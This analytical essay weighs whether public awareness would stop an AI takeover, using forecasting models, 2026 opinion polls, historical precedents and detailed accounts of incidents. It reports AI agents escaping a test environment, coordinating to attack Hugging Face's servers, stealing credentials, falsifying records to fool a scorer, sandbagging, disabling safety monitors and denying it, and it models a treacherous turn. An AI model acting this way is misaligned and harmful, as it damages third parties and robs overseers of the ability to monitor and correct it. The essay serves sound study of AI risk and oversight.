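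The examples are hard to weigh as evidence. When a predicted disaster does not happen, either people prevented it or the danger was never large, and the year-2000 problem could be either. A list of averted disasters also leaves out the ones that people failed to avert, and another reader supplied several. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War but failed. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but the owners had provided too few lifeboats and the crew did not fill the ones they had. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders assumed that central banks had solved the problem of recessions.

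Schubert replied that his claim was only that people sleepwalk less often than forecasters expect, not that they never do. Testing this would require a representative sample of past predictions, including those that came true, and nobody in the discussion had one.

He also called the bias a *pro tanto* reason for optimism, meaning it counts for something but other reasons may outweigh it. He added that researchers who study existential risk have thought about the problem at length and may have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it. He thought it would be dangerous to use the argument as a reason to do less about such risks.

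After reading the objections, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast or be hard to observe, or people may put more immediate concerns first. Conflicts may prevent people from cooperating, as in 1914, or each party may leave the work to others, as with climate change. The problem may prove technically harder than people first thought. He suggested that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, might be hard to observe. He also guessed that forecasters distinguish too little between situations that meet these conditions and those that don't, so they may underestimate sleepwalking in the worst cases even if they overestimate it on average.

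People who fear an AI takeover think it could meet every condition on the list. If they are right, forecasters' average record is a poor guide to this forecast. Sceptics can reply that AI is unusually easy to observe, since its developers test it constantly and the press reports its failures.

Nor can anyone simply subtract sleepwalk bias from the published estimates, since some of them, like Joseph Carlsmith's, already include a large human response.

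### Forecasts that change what happens

A self-defeating prediction is a forecast that becomes less likely to come true because people hear it and react. Most forecasts are not self-defeating. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that predicting when the sun will swallow the earth does not affect the sun. But a forecast of a pandemic changes how people behave, and a forecast of floods may lead a government to build dikes.

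A small model shows how much this could reduce the risk from AI. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody takes precautions, and that people take more precautions the more likely they think disaster is. If q is the chance that the public believes in, and p is the actual chance, then

p = 0.5 × (1 − q).

If people think disaster is impossible (q = 0), its actual chance, p, is 50 per cent. If they are certain of it (q = 1), p is zero. Both beliefs are badly wrong. A forecast is stable only if it is still correct after everyone has heard it and reacted, which requires p = q. Since p = 0.5 × (1 − q), the only stable forecast is q = 1/3.

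People could find this value by trial and error. If they first believe the chance of a takeover is 50 per cent, their precautions lower the actual chance to 25 per cent. Once they learn this they relax, and the chance rises to 37.5 per cent. They then take more precautions, and it falls to about 31 per cent. Each error is half the size of the one before, so the forecasts settle at a third.

In this model, awareness lowers the risk from 50 to 33 per cent but cannot remove it. People take precautions out of fear, so if the risk fell close to zero and they knew this, they would stop taking the precautions that kept it there. Doubling the strength of the response, so that p = 0.5 × (1 − 2q), lowers the stable risk only to 25 per cent.

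In practice, precautions may last longer than the fear that produced them. A law can stay in force after voters lose interest, which would push the risk below a third. On the other hand, the model assumes that worry turns into precautions at once. The public does not run AI companies and can influence them only through elections, regulators, customers or courts.

A reader of the post on self-defeating predictions pointed out that if the actual chance of an event changes smoothly as the forecast changes, at least one forecast must stay correct after people respond to it, so forecasters face no real paradox. If the response jumps, there may be no such forecast. Suppose governments did nothing while they believed the chance of a takeover was below 30 per cent, but at 30 per cent or more took drastic measures that cut the actual chance from 50 to 5 per cent. Any forecast below 30 per cent would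 then be too low, and any other forecast would be too high. The reader considered such cases unusual, but governments do sometimes respond in jumps, for example when a legislature passes a bill.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by making conditional predictions, such as a 50 per cent risk if nobody responds and a 5 per cent risk if governments regulate strictly. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that forecasters disagree about AI partly because they assume different responses without saying so. This fits Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that their two groups disagreed about how adequately society would respond.

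In this model, the awareness argument is a bad reason to relax. Someone who stops worrying because others will deal with the danger is relying on those others to keep worrying. If everyone reasoned this way, q would fall to zero and the risk would return to 50 per cent. Schubert made the same point when he wrote that optimistic predictions may also be self-defeating.

### How the premises combine

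Michael Shermer multiplied five conditions for a disaster and got a reassuringly small number. The same arithmetic applies to the five conditions for a rescue. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each premise of the awareness argument has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

So someone could think every premise probable and still expect people to fail two times out of three.

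That calculation allows for only one attempt. People might catch a misaligned system during testing. If they missed it there, they might stop it after a first harmful incident, or later, when it began to acquire money and computing power. Three independent attempts, each with a 33 per cent chance, would give

1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.70.

A takeover would have to get past every attempt to stop it, because one successful attempt would be enough to prevent it. This is the best answer to anyone who dismisses the awareness argument because it has many steps.

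Both results depend heavily on the probability assigned to each premise. At 95 per cent per premise, a single attempt has a 77 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is almost 99 per cent. At 50 per cent per premise, those chances fall to 3 and 9 per cent.

The argument also assumes that attempts to prevent a takeover are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. But three review teams might use the same monitoring software and miss the same problems. Three agencies might answer to one president who thinks the danger is a hoax. A system that had learned to behave well whenever people were watching would probably pass every inspection.

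Suppose that knowledge, ability and will each either hold on all three occasions or fail on all three, while recognition and the effect of the action still vary independently. The chance of at least one success then falls from 70 to 49 per cent. Further attempts would hardly raise it, because the chance that knowledge, ability and will all hold is only 51 per cent.

Dependence can also work in people's favour. After almost missing a warning shot, engineers may install better monitoring, which makes them more likely to catch the next one. But people can learn this way only if the early failures are small enough to recover from.

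### Four kinds of awareness

"Everyone knows" can mean several things, and they support different premises. In the weakest sense, it means that people have seen films about the danger. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* knows the idea that machines might turn against people, but may regard it as fiction, like vampires and alien invasions. At most, this supports the premise that people know of the danger in general.

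General worry is a belief that real AI systems might do serious harm. It gives politicians a reason to care and makes the first premise much more likely to be true. But people who worry about AI may still be unable to tell a dangerous system from a faulty one.

The second premise requires someone to recognise a specific case, which means judging correctly that a particular system is doing something dangerous at the time. A small number of well-placed people could do this. The average voter's opinion matters less here than the skill of the engineers who read the logs and whether anyone listens to those engineers.

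Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Common knowledge affects whether people choose to act. Ten directors of a company might each be privately alarmed about a product but not propose a delay because each is convinced that the other nine are calm. If one director admits to being worried, the others may quickly agree, although nobody has learned anything new about the product.

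### What the polls of 2026 measured

Three polls asked Americans about AI in the second half of September 2026, just after its dangers had become national news. CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026* (2026) records what the public was hearing. Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, said superintelligence would be smart enough to kill people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about human extinction, he said he had none and that his concern was losing to China.

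CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of 3 points. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC on 24–28 September, with a margin of 2.9 points.

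None of these results measures how many people know the idea only from films, but one interview is suggestive. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He was aware of the danger, but said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

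The polls measure general worry best, and they show that it is widespread. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

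This worry began well before 2026. In May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a YouGov poll of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In August 2025, 67 per cent of Americans expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

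The alarming incidents of summer 2026 do not seem to have raised public concern much. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that on 17–23 February 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent at about the right pace and 2 per cent too slowly. An Economist poll by YouGov (2026) on 9–11 May put the share who thought it was too quick at 71 per cent. AP-NORC's 64 per cent came after the attack on Hugging Face and the industry's calls for a slowdown. These comparisons are rough because the pollsters used different wording and different sets of answers. Pew recorded 16 per cent as unsure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Reuters/Ipsos asked one question in both August and September, and the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent, a change no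 larger than the poll's margin of error.

General worry also covers many different dangers. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October, which The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports, asked people to rate several risks separately. These are the shares who saw a "high risk":

| Danger | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
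| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

Extinction differs from a takeover. The closest item to gradual disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to decide for themselves, which nearly twice as many people rated a high risk. Other polls used even broader questions. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose several words. In that poll, 54 per cent chose "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical". Someone who chose "skeptical" might doubt that AI is safe, or that it is as powerful as its makers claim.

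There is much less evidence on whether people would recognise a specific case. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 that tested what they knew about AI's abilities. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to take steps to avoid being shut down. Which answers counted as correct depended on the institute's view of what AI can do. In the poll for the Economist on 29 May–1 June, YouGov found that 43 per cent thought AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than a human's and 21 per cent thought they were about the same. People who underestimate a system's abilities may not look for the danger, though this matters less if specialists are looking.

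The best evidence on whether people know that others know about the danger is indirect. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Common knowledge usually forms when warnings are this public and hard to miss, but the question did not cover what people thought their neighbours or representatives believed.

Many Americans also doubt that companies or politicians will deal with the danger. In its September poll, CBS News found that people tended not to think AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves. AP-NORC found later that month that 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and that 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of it. Such doubts can make people less willing to act, since few people will make sacrifices for something they think will fail. Whether the doubts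 are justified depends on what governments do, and their record on ozone, nuclear weapons and pandemics is mixed.

### Slower, but not stopped

The fourth premise is about choice, and the public's views are more mixed than its worry suggests. In the September CBS News poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it to stay competitive, and to do so faster than China. They also expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. Similarly, in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, with the rest unsure or not answering.

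Amodei had said almost the same the weekend before: "What we need to do is not stop. We need to slow down." He called competition with China the toughest part of the problem and said developers could take much more time without it. The polls cannot show whether he had persuaded people or they already agreed with him, though the 2023 result reported by Vox suggests many had wanted a slowdown for years.

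Support for staying ahead of China depends on how pollsters ask about it. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, against 23 per cent for staying ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when 1,001 registered voters were given a similar choice on 12–15 December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. AP-NORC instead asked people to rate each goal separately. Slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as extremely or very important, compared with eight in ten for human control.

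These results are consistent with those of CBS News if most people want both safety and the lead, and would put safety first if they had to choose. But survey respondents don't face the consequences of their choice. Those who pick safety could change their answer under the pressure of a real race, for example if a Chinese company released a better model.

Slowing AI development would still strengthen the awareness argument, because it would give people more time to recognise a dangerous system and find out which countermeasures work. It would help less once a takeover had begun, when people might have to switch off systems they relied on. Support for slower development is weak evidence that people would agree to switch them off.

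A slowdown that kept America's lead would probably require an agreement with China, and Americans are divided about seeking one. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May. Six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act on its own. Independents split evenly.

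## Whether the danger would be noticed in time

The awareness argument's second premise is that if a takeover began, somebody would recognise it in time. People would be more likely to recognise it if smaller incidents had already taught them what to look for. Such an incident, called a warning shot, helps only if somebody sees it, people correctly understand what caused it, and enough time remains to act on what they have learned.

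The fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967 met all three conditions. Nobody could miss it. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the fire to its probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They then had time to change the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. The COVID-19 pandemic met the first condition but not the second, since researchers still dispute whether it began with a laboratory leak.

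Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use both examples in *Will there be warning shots?* and expect AI incidents to be more like the pandemic. They argue that when a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

### Whether small failures come first

Sceptics have a good reason to expect warning shots. Developers improve their models in steps, so systems that can barely break out of a test should exist well before systems that can defeat a government. Developers also run many copies of each model, so some of the weaker systems will try things they are not yet good enough to get away with, and people will see them fail.

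The treacherous turn is the main reason to doubt this. A misaligned system that would gain from taking control may also gain from waiting until it can succeed. Suppose that, measured by its own goals, continuing to behave well is worth B to the system, taking control is worth W, and a failed attempt is worth L. If p is its chance of success, an attempt is worth more than good behaviour only when

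pW + (1 − p)L > B, which means p > (B − L)/(W − L).

If W is 100, B is 20 and L is 0, the threshold is 20 per cent. While p is below that, the system behaves just as a harmless one would. Its abilities may improve until p passes 20 per cent, and no one could tell from its past behaviour that this was about to happen. The system doesn't need to do this calculation, because training that punishes failed attempts could produce the same pattern.

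The formula also shows why some systems would act too early. Developers often replace a model within months, so a system whose goals differ from its successor's may gain little by waiting. If B is 2 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, and an attempt at that point would fail 49 times out of 50. Other systems would overestimate their chances. If each of 300 misaligned systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of acting too early and getting caught, the chance of at least one such case would be

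1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The best reply to the treacherous turn argument is that every misaligned system would have to wait and judge correctly when to act. If even one acted clumsily, people could learn from it what the danger looks like.

The reply is weaker if the 300 systems are copies of one model, because copies would tend to make the same judgement. Developers also train their models against the misbehaviour they catch. This may remove the underlying problem, or only the systems that act early, leaving the ones that wait. In the second case, people would see fewer incidents just as the danger grew.

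Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from early failures. They argue that a system capable of taking over would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would come from a much less capable one. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might conclude that the world needed better AI for defence. In August 2025 they predicted that people would get used to the signs, and that it would not be news when AI systems tried a little harder to escape. This was half wrong, because the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made headlines around the world, although the polls suggest that it hardly changed how worried Americans were.

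### Systems that recognise tests

Developers can look for dangerous behaviour before it causes an accident by putting a model in a situation where it could gain by misbehaving and watching what it does. The test works only if the model behaves as it would outside the test.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research tested models for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI then trained two of its models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted these results.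 A model that had learned to spot the test would score well even if it had not learned to be honest.

Suppose that 10 per cent of models have hidden aims, recognise every test and always pass. The rest are sound and pass 95 per cent of the time. When a model passes, the chance that it has hidden aims is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.105,

so passing has made it look very slightly worse. Now suppose that models with hidden aims recognise only half of the tests, independently of one another, and fail the rest. A model that passes five tests in a row then has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of having hidden aims. Tests are therefore worth a great deal as long as some of them are convincing.

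A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. People would then underestimate what it can do and might watch it less closely. Apollo Research demonstrated this in 2024 by giving models an arithmetic test along with documents saying that their developers would remove some of their abilities if they scored high. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored lower than they had without the documents. Ordinary training discourages sandbagging because it rewards high scores. The agents that attacked Hugging Face revealed themselves by going to extraordinary lengths to score well.

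Developers can also use people or other models to look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they act. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it warned that such monitoring had become harder. In its document on the model, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning compared with earlier models.

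OpenAI also had evidence that Astra misbehaves less than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This suggests that the company learned something from the warning. However, OpenAI acknowledges that such results can show less when a model is aware that it is being tested.

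Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Unnoticed misbehaviour can then increase even as total misbehaviour falls. If a model misbehaves 100 times a month and its monitors catch 90 cases, 10 go unnoticed. If its successor misbehaves 50 times a month but the monitors catch only 60 per cent of cases, 20 go unnoticed. The successor would look safer because recorded cases would fall from 90 to 30, even though the number of unnoticed cases had doubled.

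### What the agents did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of people noticing, or failing to notice, misaligned agents outside an experiment designed to produce them. It began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more persistent model that it never meant to release. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and ran each agent in an environment that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and the other agents.

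Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to use shared software as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, assigned one another work and formed teams. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

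According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The first known message on such a board dates from 12 May, when an agent asked whether another agent could supply a file it could not reach. The table shows when people noticed something and how they responded.

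| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board in June |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using shared software as a message board during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared software had failed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator's powers over it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
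| 13–16 July | Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems | It cut off the intruder and published the news |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |

The link emerged partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points to when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

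On 27 June, staff saw the behaviour two weeks before the breach but did not understand what it meant. On 5 July, they understood it as a break-in and dealt with it as one. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, but it caught agents running on a different unreleased model while they were gaining control of parts of OpenAI's own systems.

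No agent raised the alarm either. Leech and Fraser (2026) report in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* that about 50 agents declined to join the attack, and that between three and six considered contacting a human, in some cases only to trick the person into giving them information. The incident did not support Eric Schmidt's 2016 suggestion that AI systems might help people notice a danger.

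### Why the agents did it

The two August reports give different motives for the agents' behavior. In OpenAI's account, the agents were cheating by looking for solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any task. In their written reasoning, the agents dismissed these answers as useless, because a paper about the test suggested that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check for how answers were obtained, so the agents could have just handed theirs in.

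If the agents only wanted an answer sheet, the incident was a familiar kind of cheating on a larger scale. But if they were studying how to deceive whatever judged them, the danger is closer to the one people fear, because a system that can deceive its judges can also hide other things. The investigators based their account on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, so it is hard to dismiss. Leech and Fraser add that about two-thirds of the agents that newly joined the attack gave a general interest in obtaining infrastructure and credentials as a reason. This fits Steve Omohundro's argument that such things are useful for almost any goal. Neither report gives evidence that the agents aimed to control anything beyond what would help with the test.

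The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small trials that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out having missed better falsifications. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

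The investigation had its own limits. Its three investigators could not read so many long transcripts in six days, so they relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which left out the events of May and most of June, and it could remove confidential material from their report. It did not pay them. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

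### What came out late

On 4 September, nine days after the two reports appeared, outside researchers published evidence of an earlier outbreak. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz 2026) says they found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, many of them on an obscure German wiki. The agents had ordinary web-search tasks and were only supposed to read the internet, but in May and June they used the wiki to share answers. Its administrator kept deleting their messages and got into an editing war with them. So someone outside OpenAI had seen the behaviour in June, but probably had little chance of knowing what it was.

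OpenAI's technical report had not mentioned the episode. The researchers believe the company knew about it, partly because visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses reached the wiki on 21 and 22 June, just before the agents' activity died out. That evidence is circumstantial. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the episode at once. Disclosure would have brought in outsiders with more reason to be alarmed. But OpenAI's own staff saw a similar message board on 27 June and let the test continue, so information alone might not have prevented the attack.

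Both sides can use this record. Supporters of the awareness argument can point out that the victim ended the attack within three days, OpenAI found its cause within nine days of the first break-in, and the public knew a day later. OpenAI then gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts and traced the behaviour to training runs that had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. This was closer to NASA's kind of investigation than Yudkowsky and Soares had expected. The company has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and it says the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it when it already knew what to look for, and the monitoring depends on reasoning that Astra has made harder to follow.

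One point against the argument is that OpenAI took eight weeks to get from its first observation to a correct understanding. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Leech and Fraser count three times when OpenAI detected a problem but dismissed it or did not pass it on. They also point out that all this happened on OpenAI's own computers, in something close to English. The agents were hardly trying to hide from people, so this was an easy test of whether OpenAI would recognize the danger.

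Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a gloomier conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could draw in newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and slowly gain control of the company's work. She judges the incident to be "more than 50%" of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a takeover. No scale exists for that distance, so the figure shows little more than how alarmed she is. Her argument about concealment is stronger, because the agents had the skill to falsify records that humans would read but happened to be focused on a scorer.

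### The incidents that followed

More reports of such cases soon followed. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. People whose job was to look for such behaviour found it, which is how the awareness argument is supposed to work.

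In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month, Global News reported that the company's agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). By then OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). With so many episodes, some misbehaviour will very likely come to light, but people cannot study each case as carefully as they studied the Hugging Face attack, and a serious one could go unread among thousands of trivial ones.

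In two cases in October, AI agents interfered with monitoring. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent that had been told not to post messages in the company's chat system took this as a reason to switch off safety alerts to the security team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) explains that the monitor kept recording problems, but no human heard about them. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that an Astra agent had removed a monitor while copying the design of another program, then denied it when the user asked. Both agents had considered whether the monitoring should stay. OpenAI gave neither case its top severity rating, and no automatic system stopped either agent.

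OpenAI published both cases about two weeks later, whereas it had taken much longer to understand the events of May. It has since changed the system that reviews its agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. But the episodes show how the danger could go unnoticed, because an observer who relied on the alerts, or on what the agent said, would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The problem also appeared in another company's models. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, describes how the research firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The firm said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. About 40 of them probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential information. Epoch AI noticed, but could not confirm which model the agents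 used.

### How a warning gets explained away

Almost every incident of 2026 had an innocent explanation that was partly true. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The facts support much of this. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems during the test when they ran with the same instructions and controls as its customers' versions.

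A faulty test triggered the agents' behaviour, but it does not explain why hundreds of them responded by breaking into another company. Ordinary work also includes many tasks that turn out to be impossible. The agents in the wiki episode had only been looking things up, which weakens the explanation that the agents behind the break-in misbehaved because OpenAI had asked them to practise hacking.

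Early accounts can also be too generous because evidence takes time to arrive. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not even have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and had joined it anyway. Many people who read the Fortune article will not have read the later report.

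The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the agents in the October cases were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. To find out, the company plans to compare pairs of similar tasks. For example, both tasks might include the same awkward instruction, but following it too literally would remove a monitor in one and something unimportant in the other. An overzealous agent would remove both equally often, while an evasive one would remove the monitor more often.

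According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, but OpenAI began releasing Astra eight days after the August reports.

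Ambiguous incidents can add up to strong evidence if people consider them together. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI agents have a general tendency to escape control, and that each incident is twice as likely if they do. One incident raises the estimate only to about 2 per cent, so dismissing it is reasonable. Ten independent incidents would double the odds ten times, from 1:99 to about 10:1 in favour. But someone who explains away each incident separately and returns to 1 per cent each time will still be at 1 per cent after the tenth. Many of the 2026 incidents involved related models from one company, so they are not independent, and ten of them would be weaker evidence than ten independent incidents but stronger evidence than one.

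Observers can also raise false alarms. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence was the cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary faults, such as a router installation at the regulator and a software bug at the bank. Engineers could check what had failed, and no evidence supported the suspicion. If such alarms become common, officials may be slower to believe a real one, especially if the evidence is an AI system's working notes and only employees of the company that built it can read them.

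## Whether governments act on a danger the public recognises

Even when an alarm is real and officials believe it, someone with enough power has to act on it. An AI company can stop its own systems, but only a government can compel every company in a country to stop. The third and fourth premises of the awareness argument therefore depend heavily on governments being able to act and choosing to do so despite the drawbacks. Governments have faced large, widely recognised dangers before, with very different results.

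### Four earlier dangers

| Danger | Visibility of harm | Cost of acting | Who had to agree | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | A measured hole over Antarctica from 1985, but few identifiable victims | Moderate, since substitutes were on the way | A few dozen governments and a small number of chemical companies | Decades | A binding treaty in 1987, and a slowly recovering ozone layer |
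| Nuclear weapons | Unmistakable after Hiroshima | High, since each side would give up military power | Two superpowers at first, and nine nuclear-armed states now | Decades overall, but minutes in a crisis | Limits on testing and spread, with more than 12,000 warheads remaining |
| Pandemics after COVID-19 | Millions of deaths and disruption everywhere | Small compared with the damage | One legislature for national funding, nearly all states for global rules | Unknown | Some new money and rules, but much less than experts wanted |
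| Year 2000 computer bug | Almost none before the date, though engineers could test for it | Several hundred billion dollars worldwide | Nobody, since each organisation could repair its own systems | A fixed deadline | Repairs largely finished in time, and few serious failures |

How visible a danger is does not explain whether governments act on it. COVID-19 affected nearly everyone alive, yet the US Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending plan. Companies and governments paid to fix the year-2000 bug when it had hurt almost nobody.

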